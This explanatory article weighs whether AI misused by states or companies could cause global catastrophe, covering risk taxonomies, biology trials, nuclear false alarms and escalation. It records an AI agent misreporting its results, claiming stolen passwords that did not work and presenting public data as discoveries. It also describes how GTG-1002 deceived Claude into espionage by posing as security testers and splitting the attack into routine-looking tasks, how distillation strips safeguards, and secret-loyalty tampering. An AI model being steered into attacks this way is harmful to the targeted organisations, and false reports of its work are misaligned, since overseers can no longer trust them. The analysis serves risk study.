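# Whether artificial intelligence misused by companies or governments could lead to global catastrophe

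## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

Governments and large companies control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep such systems from doing harm, ask whether a system held by a government or company could cause a global catastrophe. The holder might order something terrible and the system might carry it out. Someone might have secretly altered the system. Or the system might act in ways that its holder never ordered and cannot stop in time. The catastrophes they discuss include pandemics from engineered germs, wars that begin by mistake and dictatorships that nobody can remove. Critics answer that these scenarios depend on many uncertain steps and draw attention away from harm that AI already does.

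People feared thinking machines before any existed. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes more capable by doing the research that improves AI. In these passages, both men treat the machine itself as the danger and say little about its owner.

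The present debate took shape in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May. The statement is a single sentence, which ranks preventing human extinction by AI with preventing pandemics and nuclear war as a task for the whole world. Hundreds of experts signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some critics suspected that it was public relations, since a company benefits when the public believes its product is that powerful. The statement does not explain how AI might kill everyone or who would be at fault.

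A paper from the same centre soon supplied mechanisms. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers into four sources:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to do harm on a large scale.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies or militaries to deploy unsafe systems, though this is in nobody's interest.
- **Organisational risks:** accidents of the kind that destroyed the Challenger space shuttle, and also the leak or theft of a model.
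- **Rogue AI:** people lose control of a system more intelligent than they are. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field.

The scheme sorts dangers by cause, not by who controls the AI system, so governments and companies appear under all four headings. For biological attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that sects and disturbed individuals are a larger danger than states. A question about misuse by governments or companies therefore needs some further distinctions.

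### The systems and their holders

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to answer a question. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, which are saved as a file, so anyone who copies that file has the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

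Copying a finished AI model, or changing how it behaves, can cost far less than making it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes initial training as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, in which the developer then refines the model's behaviour with selected examples, rewards and penalties, takes much less computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model for about 10,000 dollars.

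A model alone takes an input and returns an output. An agent is a model inside software that lets it carry out many steps with little human direction. It plans, uses a web browser or operates a computer, stores notes, checks the result and continues. This matters for safety because a person who reads a bad answer can ignore it, but an agent may have acted on a bad plan before anyone reads it.

Few organisations can pay for the chips, data and specialists that a frontier model requires, and those that can are mostly companies. A government can buy access from them, use its legal powers over firms on its territory, or fund its own project. Outsiders know little about how the leading developers build and test their models, and they know least about the systems a company runs only in-house, which may well include the strongest one.

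The phrase "a few holders" needs qualifying, because some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download for free. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, estimates that these open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the ability. The large holders also have an advantage in quantity, because running a model takes chips, and a group that downloads the weights still lacks the data centres to run a hundred thousand copies at once.

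### From disaster to permanent loss

A global catastrophe is serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets it at a disaster that affects about a tenth of the world's population. The Black Death killed roughly that share. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 3 to 6 per cent, and would fall short if only deaths counted. But Grey and Segerie count people affected, a test loose enough to include mass unemployment.

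A global catastrophe is existential if humanity never recovers from it, and extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes three endpoints.

1. **Human extinction.** No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions and left survivors would not meet this definition.
2. **Irreversible civilisational collapse.** People may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. Recovery would not have to bring back today's institutions or technology.
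3. **Permanent human disempowerment.** Humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with any realistic means of getting it back. People might still be numerous, healthy and rich.

In the third definition, Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be spread among people before it counts as humanity's. This matters a good deal when a government holds the AI. Suppose one ruler uses AI to watch and police everybody else, and governs the world permanently. A human being is still in charge, but it seems perverse to say that one man's influence preserves that of his eight billion subjects. The sensible reading is that such a world has reached the third endpoint. Its permanence is usually called lock-in, which means a political order so well protected that nobody can change it from inside or outside.

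Most of Sienicki and Sienicki's paper concerns the steps between a first failure and any of these endpoints. In their illustrative pathway, an AI system contributes to something hazardous, which has real-world effects that spread widely. Attempts to intervene fail, and a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation results. Survival or recovery then fails too, and the loss is permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. A model's high score in a biology examination is relevant to the start of such a pathway, but it is no evidence that a laboratory could make a dangerous germ, that quarantine would fail, or that the survivors could never rebuild.

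The pathway has six links, and its overall probability depends heavily on how likely each one is. In an illustration with invented figures, if each link had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole pathway would have a chance of about 26 per cent. At 50 per cent per link, the chance falls below 2 per cent. A story can therefore be believable at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Catastrophe could be more likely than this calculation suggests, though, because there may be many different pathways, so that blocking one leaves the rest, and some of them skip steps.

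Sienicki and Sienicki also give the sum in a compact form. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a causal part, E the arrival of any of the three endpoints, and Q the chance that humanity avoids all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of avoiding the endpoints afterwards is 95 per cent (again invented figures), the product is 10 per cent of 5 per cent, or half of one per cent. The last term covers endpoints that arrive without a disaster, such as a slow handover of decisions to machines that people later find they cannot reverse. The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability and proves nothing about AI, and its two inventors supply no estimates for it. It is useful for keeping track of which term a piece of evidence affects. For example, showing that AI could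 help to kill millions gives a reason to raise P(C) but does not address Q.

### Misuse, instability and corruption

Misuse is harm that results when the people who control an AI system use it for a harmful end and the system works as they intend. *Against racing to AGI* treats misuse as a danger in its own right.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a scenario in which a group gains control of an AGI, wins a decisive advantage over everybody else and uses it to dominate the world. The AGI in this scenario is aligned. Making a system more obedient does not prevent people from misusing it and, if anything, makes it more useful to them.

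Instability means that an AI system acts outside its holder's orders or drives events faster than its holder can direct them. Causes include misalignment, in which a system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended, and simple errors made at high speed. Neither requires the system to be conscious or hostile.

Corruption is a change to an AI system, hidden from those who rely on it, that makes it serve someone else or behave harmfully. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls secret interference during development "tampering", and gives the example of hidden code that lets an unauthorised person take control.

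Competition can do harm without any of these intentions. Two companies might each cut a month of safety tests because the other has done so, even though neither wants an accident and each would keep the tests if its rival did. Hendrycks and colleagues count such a race as a source of risk in itself, while Grey and Segerie say it makes other risks more likely and more severe. The second view fits the present question better, because cutting tests harms nobody until a system fails or somebody abuses it. But a race needs a different remedy from intentional harm, because it has no culprit to punish.

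Three invented cases test these distinctions.

If a state releases a pathogen that it designed with AI, that is misuse, because the state gave the order and the system followed its instructions. An accidental escape of the same pathogen from a laboratory would not be misuse. If the state acted because it believed a rival was building the same weapon, competition contributed to the decision, but the release is still misuse. Whether AI deserves much of the blame depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it. Hendrycks and colleagues count 15 countries that developed biological weapons in the twentieth century, all without AI of this kind.

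*A warning system reports an attack that is not happening.* Nobody ordered the false report. If officers have an hour to check the alarm, it is only a fault. If it sets off responses faster than they can check it, it is instability. If an enemy had secretly altered the system to produce the report, it would be corruption. An enemy might also feed the sensors a false signal without altering the system, which fits none of the three definitions neatly because the deception would be deliberate but the system would be intact.

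If a ruler's AI police secretly obey a contractor, the ruler has a corrupted system. Specifically, the system has a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into a model, to serve a particular person or group. For the contractor, the system works as intended, and using it to take over the country would be misuse. The same event can therefore involve both corruption, which concerns who really commands the system, and misuse, which concerns what the commander does with it.

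### The argument and the word "could"

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. States or companies have, or will have, AI able to do harm on a world scale.
2. Somebody will misuse or corrupt such a system, or one will become unstable.
3. The existing restraints will fail.
4. The harm will be global, and perhaps permanent.

States with large nuclear arsenals can already do harm on a world scale without AI, which can make the first premise look true for the wrong reason. The premise depends on what AI adds to an actor's power to destroy, and that may be quite different for a company that has never owned a weapon than for a nuclear state.

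The second premise is the easiest of the four to believe because a single case is enough to establish it. Small failures are common, and Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. But an unfair hiring program or a crashed car is not the kind of system the first premise describes. Better tests are the behaviour of AI in nuclear and military crises, agents that act outside their orders, tampered models with hidden loyalties, and the use of AI to seize power.

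The third premise depends on what restrains governments and companies: laws, rivals, fear of retaliation, technical safeguards, and people who refuse orders. Some of these restraints may weaken as AI improves. In an AI-enabled coup, for example, a small group seizes power using AI instead of the human supporters it would once have needed, so soldiers can no longer stop it by refusing to shoot.

The fourth premise deserves the most suspicion because it contains much of the conclusion. The contractor's coup would be a national disaster, and calling it a global one requires an explanation of how the harm would reach other countries. "Perhaps permanent" needs a further argument, the hardest part of which is showing that AI could make a tyranny permanent. A person with a moderate view of AI risk can accept the first two premises and reject the last two.

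The premises use the word "will", and together they would show that a catastrophe is coming. The question is only whether one *could* come. An argument for "could" has to describe one course of events in which all four premises hold at once and no step conflicts with the evidence. It is not enough to show separately that states could have such AI, that somebody could misuse it, that restraints could fail and that the harm could be global, because four things that are each possible may not be possible together. Suppose that any AI able to design a new pathogen could also design the vaccine, and that factories could make it in time. The vaccine would then be a working restraint, so the first and third premises could not both be true, at least for this route to catastrophe.

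The claim that misused AI probably will lead to global catastrophe needs far more support than the claim that it could, because it requires some idea of how often such a course of events would occur. Hendrycks and colleagues ask what could go wrong and do not estimate how often it would. They say that some of their scenarios are likelier than others and that some exclude one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on risks from future abilities as a mixture of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory, none of which yields a frequency. Expert surveys and forecasts give numbers, but these are judgements.

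People who agree that a catastrophe is unlikely can still disagree about what to do. Some researchers argue that irreversible losses deserve priority even then, because nobody can learn from the mistake afterwards. Others would spend more of the effort on harm that is happening now. They disagree about how much precaution to take, and a person can support extensive precautions while thinking that the catastrophe will probably never happen.

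## What AI adds to a state's power to destroy

A government that wants to do harm on a world scale starts with laboratories, trained staff, money, secrecy laws and, in nine countries, nuclear warheads, none of which a lone attacker has. AI advice on laboratory technique might therefore greatly increase what an amateur can do but be nearly useless to a government that already employs virologists. Testing the first premise requires measuring how much AI helps an organisation that is already strong, but the best-controlled experiment in biology measured how much it helps beginners.

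AI could strengthen a state's power to destroy in several ways. It could do skilled work, so that a weapons project needs fewer engineers and has fewer people who might leak it or refuse to go on. It could carry out an attack faster than defenders can respond. It might also help to invent a weapon that no state has today. There is now fairly good evidence that AI can do some of the skilled work, but little evidence that it can help to invent new weapons.

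### Cyberattack

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that relied largely on Claude. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

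The operators built their system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After a person entered a target, the system broke the attack into small technical jobs that looked like routine work and gave each one to a copy of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing a client's defences. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person then reviewed the findings and decided whether to break in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. A person then chose what to take away.

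In one such sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work over the whole campaign, but people still picked the targets and approved each escalation.

Outside experts doubted even the narrower claim. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, said that ordinary scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Claude had also made errors that people had to correct. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but was alarmed that the AI largely coordinated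 them.

Other critics objected to Anthropic's conduct. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that the company had given defenders no indicators of compromise, the technical traces by which other firms could recognise the same attackers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an American senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written to suit themselves. The consultant's complaint is more serious because, without those traces, outsiders cannot easily check who the attackers were or how much Claude did. LeCun's remark is about motive, and a company with something to gain may still be reporting accurately. Anthropic also reported an embarrassing weakness in Claude, which sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented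 public information as a discovery.

Whatever share of the work Claude did, it gave GTG-1002 labour and speed but no new kind of weapon. The group's tools were mostly open-source programs that professional security testers already use. A well-funded intelligence service could have hired people to do the same work, though more slowly.

Other attackers have since gained the same advantage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals and a lone activist running campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled operators. It concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. If that is right, a state's lead over everybody else is shrinking, but the damage a state can do is growing, and only that growth matters for the first premise.

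A Russian-speaking group in the same report is an example of this growth. Anthropic labels the group GTG-20006 and links its methods and targets to Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents tested its malicious software against security products and rewrote it each time it was detected, until nothing detected it. Detection used to set attackers back because somebody had to build a new tool, but here the agents did that automatically. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system.

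These groups used models well below the current best. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, the first of its models to reach that level. A company's rating of its own model is little evidence of how much a professional intelligence service would gain from it. The rating is relevant to what those who control the model could do, because the company that trained such a model can switch off the safeguards in the public version. A government with its own frontier model, or a company misusing the model it built, would not need to deceive the model as GTG-1002 had to deceive Claude.

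These campaigns stole information, and none of them destroyed anything on a large scale. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that even the most damaging cyberattack on a society would not come near extinction. The existential danger, it argues, lies in what a cyberattack might give access to, such as a biological laboratory's files or a nuclear arsenal. A global catastrophe need not come near extinction, and a cyberattack alone might cause one by cutting off power, water and payments in many countries for long enough that people starved. Nothing in the GTG-1002 record comes close to that, and the intruders had trouble telling which of their stolen passwords were real.

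### Missiles, drones and targeting software

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes six operations connected with conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni case is the most informative about how much AI adds to a group's capabilities. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range above 2,000 kilometres and another family of missiles. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. One copy of Claude wrote code for steering the vehicle, another did research and a third reviewed the first one's work. The group test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed.

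One of the Chinese users already had much more institutional support. Anthropic identifies him as a defence researcher and links the account to institutions that include the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. He had Claude build a suite of about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Partway through, he changed the default exercise to a set of 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and several air bases.

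In the weapons development cases, the users already had the hardware and the relevant expertise. Claude wrote software that a better-staffed programme would have written on its own. That help could matter a good deal in a regional war, and it probably benefits a poor armed group proportionately more than it benefits China. But a more accurate missile still does only local damage. Weapons like these could cause a global catastrophe only by starting or widening a war between states that have more destructive weapons.

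### Biology

Germs spread by themselves, so a small attack can have very large effects. This makes biological attack the most worrying of the deliberate routes to catastrophe. It is also the area where people most often mistake evidence about novices for evidence about states.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far, a randomised controlled trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt practical laboratory tasks with or without help from large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

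If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to about four people in one and five in the other. A trial with nine successes can rule out a very large effect, but it cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none. It also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed. Its more durable lesson is that the knowledge models show on written tests did not get novices through the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues note that the leading models already outperformed experts on exams about laboratory procedure and troubleshooting.

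A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemistry and built a bomb. This is compatible with the trial, which measured how ordinary beginners perform on average, because one exceptional person is enough to carry out a massacre. But an explosive does not have to be kept alive or made to spread, so his success is weak evidence that someone could teach himself to make a biological weapon.

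The argument about tacit knowledge mostly does not apply to states, because they can hire people who have that knowledge. A state might want AI to speed up its research or to create a new germ or toxin.

Anthropic distinguishes between known and novel weapons. It designed its classifiers, programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones, mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. It did not design them to stop an expert from investigating a new compound that could become either a painkiller or a poison. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it could substantially help a capable weapons programme. The card also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

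The company says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it no longer gives that assurance about today's models.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases of people seeking this help. In one, a researcher used Claude for several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers had limited him to two of the weaker models, and Anthropic estimates that he got little more than clerical help with data and study design. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for work on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a laboratory associated with a state.

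Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. It chose them because they were notable. Its review of 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that state-supported laboratories handling dangerous germs want frontier models and will evade controls to get them, but they do not show that any state has a weapons programme, let alone one that AI made possible.

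Blocking such users may not keep the ability from them for long. Chinese developers have trained their own models on very large numbers of Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the technology company Alibaba. Anthropic also found that a model trained this way can acquire dangerous biological and cyber abilities without the original's safeguards, even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects.

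### Biopreparat and the unusable weapon

Biopreparat was the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle.

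The wider Soviet programme turned smallpox into a weapon, and officials funded production on an industrial scale despite the danger to their own side. Smallpox passes from person to person, so an outbreak would not have stopped at the enemy's border. Vaccination could have protected some Soviet citizens, but an epidemic abroad would still have threatened unvaccinated citizens and the country's allies.

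A state might use AI to develop a weapon even if the weapon would endanger the state itself, and once the weapon exists it can leak or pass to a more reckless government. AI could also make a weapons programme easier to keep secret. Biopreparat had to mislead thousands of its own staff, and one of its leaders eventually told the Americans what it had done. A programme in which AI did much of the analysis might need only a few dozen people, all of whom could be trusted insiders. There is no public evidence that such a programme exists. This secrecy would help a state that already has everything else it needs, and trials that test how much AI helps novices cannot measure that benefit.

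### Could an attack kill everyone?

RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the most extreme outcome, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and worked through three routes.

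The first was nuclear war. The nine nuclear states have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team judged that some people would survive even if all of them were fired, because the population is too large and too widely scattered, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The explosions would also produce less soot than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

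Extinction by disease was harder to dismiss. A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. Extinction would therefore require somebody to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. In his article Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat and says that a combination of germs could probably approach total lethality. The report was more guarded, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes its finding that the team could not determine whether a pandemic was likely to cause extinction and could not rule it out.

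The last route was deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes would be enough, which is less than the world's annual plastic production. The report accepted this as a true extinction threat that might refute the hypothesis, but could not identify what AI would contribute. This route was thus both the strongest challenge to the hypothesis and the one that needed AI least, and a large industrial state could in principle attempt it now.

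The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction by any route: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. A government using AI already controls factories and laboratories, can give orders where an AI system would have to persuade, and has practice at keeping secrets. But it lacks the aim. No government has an obvious reason to wipe out its own people, and after the first few billion deaths it would have to keep hunting survivors while its own society collapsed.

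RAND found that extinction by these routes was not plausible unless somebody intended it. This is strong evidence against a state destroying the species as a side effect of misusing AI, but the team deliberately excluded anything short of extinction, so the finding is not evidence against a global catastrophe. Vermeer says that the nuclear war his team examined would be cataclysmic. Under Grey and Segerie's threshold of a tenth of humanity affected, an engineered germ that killed one person in a hundred could also qualify if enough others fell seriously ill.

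The RAND study also considered only dangers that people already understand. 80,000 Hours points out that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima, and suggests that AI might speed up the arrival of weapons based on very small machines, or on physics that nobody has worked out. This possibility is a reason to treat RAND's list as incomplete, but it should add very little to anyone's confidence in the first premise, because a weapon that nobody can describe gives no grounds for an estimate.

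### The case for putting war first

Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a survey for the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, covers catastrophes that could result mainly from human decisions about how to use AI powerful enough to transform society. Martin gives each class of scenario one rating for plausibility and another for severity, meaning how likely it would be to end in an existential catastrophe.

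| Class of scenario | Severity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| War that AI causes or makes worse | High | Moderate |
| Totalitarian rule over all or most of humanity | Moderate to high | Low |
| Decay that leaves civilisation fragile | Moderate to low | High |

War ranks as the biggest threat because it is the only one of the three to score at least moderately on plausibility and high on severity. Martin argues that new technologies have often proved destructive in wars, that researchers can already name AI technologies that might destabilise relations between states, and that the path from a great war to mass death needs little explanation. Decay seems more likely to him, but he sees no obvious path from it to an existential catastrophe, except through the spread of dangerous weapons.

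He describes three ways in which AI could cause or worsen a war. It might speed up weapons research so much that rivals see the future as all or nothing. It might produce weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. Or automated systems might miscalculate and escalate a crisis that nobody wanted. This last case counts as instability here, although Martin's broad definition of misuse includes it. Of the eight weapons technologies he reviews, he considers only cyberattacks and biological weapons near-term risks. He places autonomous drones and automated command in a middle group, and weapons in orbit in the distant future.

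These ratings deserve less weight than their neat arrangement makes it look. Martin says the scores behind them rest on initial intuition and are meant to show which scenarios deserve more study. He based the categories partly on a 2019 survey of researchers, whose median confidence in their own estimates was two on a seven-point scale.

The reasoning holds even without the ratings, and it explains how AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, which the other evidence did not. So far, AI has mostly been shown to give states extra labour, in the form of more computer intrusions, quicker software development and perhaps faster biological research. None of these alone could harm the whole world, but in a war between great powers they would affect arsenals that already can. 80,000 Hours estimates the chance of such a war before 2050 at one in three. That is a judgement about war from any cause,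 and AI might account for only a small part of the risk.

So the first premise holds for the largest states only in the weak sense that AI makes some of their existing means of destruction cheaper, faster or easier to hide. The case is much more speculative for a company with no weapons. It would have an unrestricted model and the chips to run many copies, but it would still need either laboratories and staff or access to someone else's arsenal.

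### Why a state might attack anyway

States able to cause a global catastrophe have not done so. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the Soviet Union never used its smallpox against an enemy. Fear of retaliation explains part of this restraint. With contagious germs, states also fear infecting their own people, and that fear would remain even if the enemy could not strike back.

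Both fears depend on a government having something left to lose. A government that is losing a war, or a ruler who expects to die when his regime falls, may care much less about what happens afterwards. The end of Nazi Germany gives evidence on both sides. Germany had nerve gas, which the Allies did not, but never used it on the battlefield, even in defeat. In March 1945, however, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry, transport and supplies. The order failed because Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and many local officials obstructed it. AI would make such an order easier to carry out to the extent that it could do these officials' jobs.

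A secure government might also attack if it thought it could get away with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this temptation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first moved far enough from its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop every dangerous individual, no global authority can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would welcome destruction. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

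One of Bostrom's examples is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union kept some of their missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to destroy all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track. Each side could then have hoped to win by attacking first, and would have known that the other had the same hope. Even a sane government that did not want war might have attacked out of fear.

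AI could create a similar situation in biology. If a state used it to design a germ and a vaccine together, and quietly vaccinated its own population, it would have less reason to fear infection. If the germ resembled a natural one, the victims might not know whom to punish. Anthropic says that a deliberate release of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that featured in one of its five cases, would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak because the disease circulates naturally.

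The plan has serious weaknesses. Viruses mutate, and nobody can test how well a vaccine will work in a pandemic that has not happened. Vaccinating a whole country against an unknown disease would also be very hard to hide. A cautious leader would see that the strike was unsafe. But the danger depends on what leaders believe, and one who relies on an AI system's forecast may too readily believe the strike is safe. 80,000 Hours cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report on a similar effect in nuclear affairs, where a state's belief that its rival has gained a new capability can be enough to upset deterrence.

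## AI in nuclear and military crises

A nuclear war could also begin without any government wanting one. Leaders who believed they were under attack might launch their weapons to avoid losing them on the ground. If an AI system had led them to believe this, or had sped up the fighting beyond their control, the cause would be instability rather than misuse. The nuclear states already have the weapons, so the risk depends on whether AI would fail in a crisis and whether anyone would catch the failure in time.

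### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites from a bunker outside Moscow. The system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command. Tensions were high because a few weeks earlier Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

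Petrov reported a false alarm instead. According to Physics Today, he later said his main reason was that a real American attack would have been a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. The alarm was indeed false, triggered by sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Popular accounts may overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. He could not launch anything himself, and Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that retaliation required confirmation from more than one source. Governments have an interest in saying that their safeguards would have worked, but it is plausible that several more people would have had to accept the alarm as real before a launch.

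### How a fault could become a war

AI could make false warnings rarer, or harder to recognise. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information. But machine-learning systems learn from examples, and nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack. Developers have to use test launches and simulations instead, and the system may give wrong results with high confidence in conditions that these left out, such as an unusual angle of the sun.

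An AI adviser's effect on Petrov's decision would have depended on its data. If it had analysed only the satellite signals, it might well have reported launches too, and he would have had to overrule two systems instead of one. The second system would have added no real evidence, since both relied on the same sensors, but he could easily have forgotten that in the middle of the night. An adviser that also received radar data could have shown him that it conflicted with the satellite signals.

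A modern language model could also have produced Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve many more than five missiles. But that argument only helps against a small false alarm, whereas an independent sensor helps against one of any size. In November 1979, a training programme on American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

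Such checks are harder when there is less time to decide. Petrov's radar evidence was useful only because he had time to wait for it. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and detection and assessment use up part of that. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) explains that the Soviet satellites promised a few extra minutes to decide. AI could provide more by analysing the data faster. The danger is that governments will respond sooner instead of using the extra time to check the warning. If one side's system lets it launch before enemy missiles land, its rival has a reason to hurry too.

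Over-trust is the tendency to accept a machine's advice because it is usually right. In March 2003, software in an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn that leaders who come to rely on AI advice might carry it out with little thought, which would effectively put the AI in charge.

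AI may already have contributed to a near miss involving suspected nuclear cargo. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, citing the US Department of War, says that an AI-assisted intelligence report in spring 2026 wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying components for nuclear weapons. American forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said in the article that an analyst appeared to have used an ordinary chatbot. Some check must have worked, though late, because the boarding did not go ahead.

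The remaining mechanism is automated forces answering each other:

1. A drone or air-defence system misreads a patrol as an attack and fires.
2. The other side's software returns fire, as its rules require.
3. The first system treats the return fire as confirmation and attacks more targets.
4. By the time commanders look, both sides have losses, and each has what looks like good evidence that the other started it.

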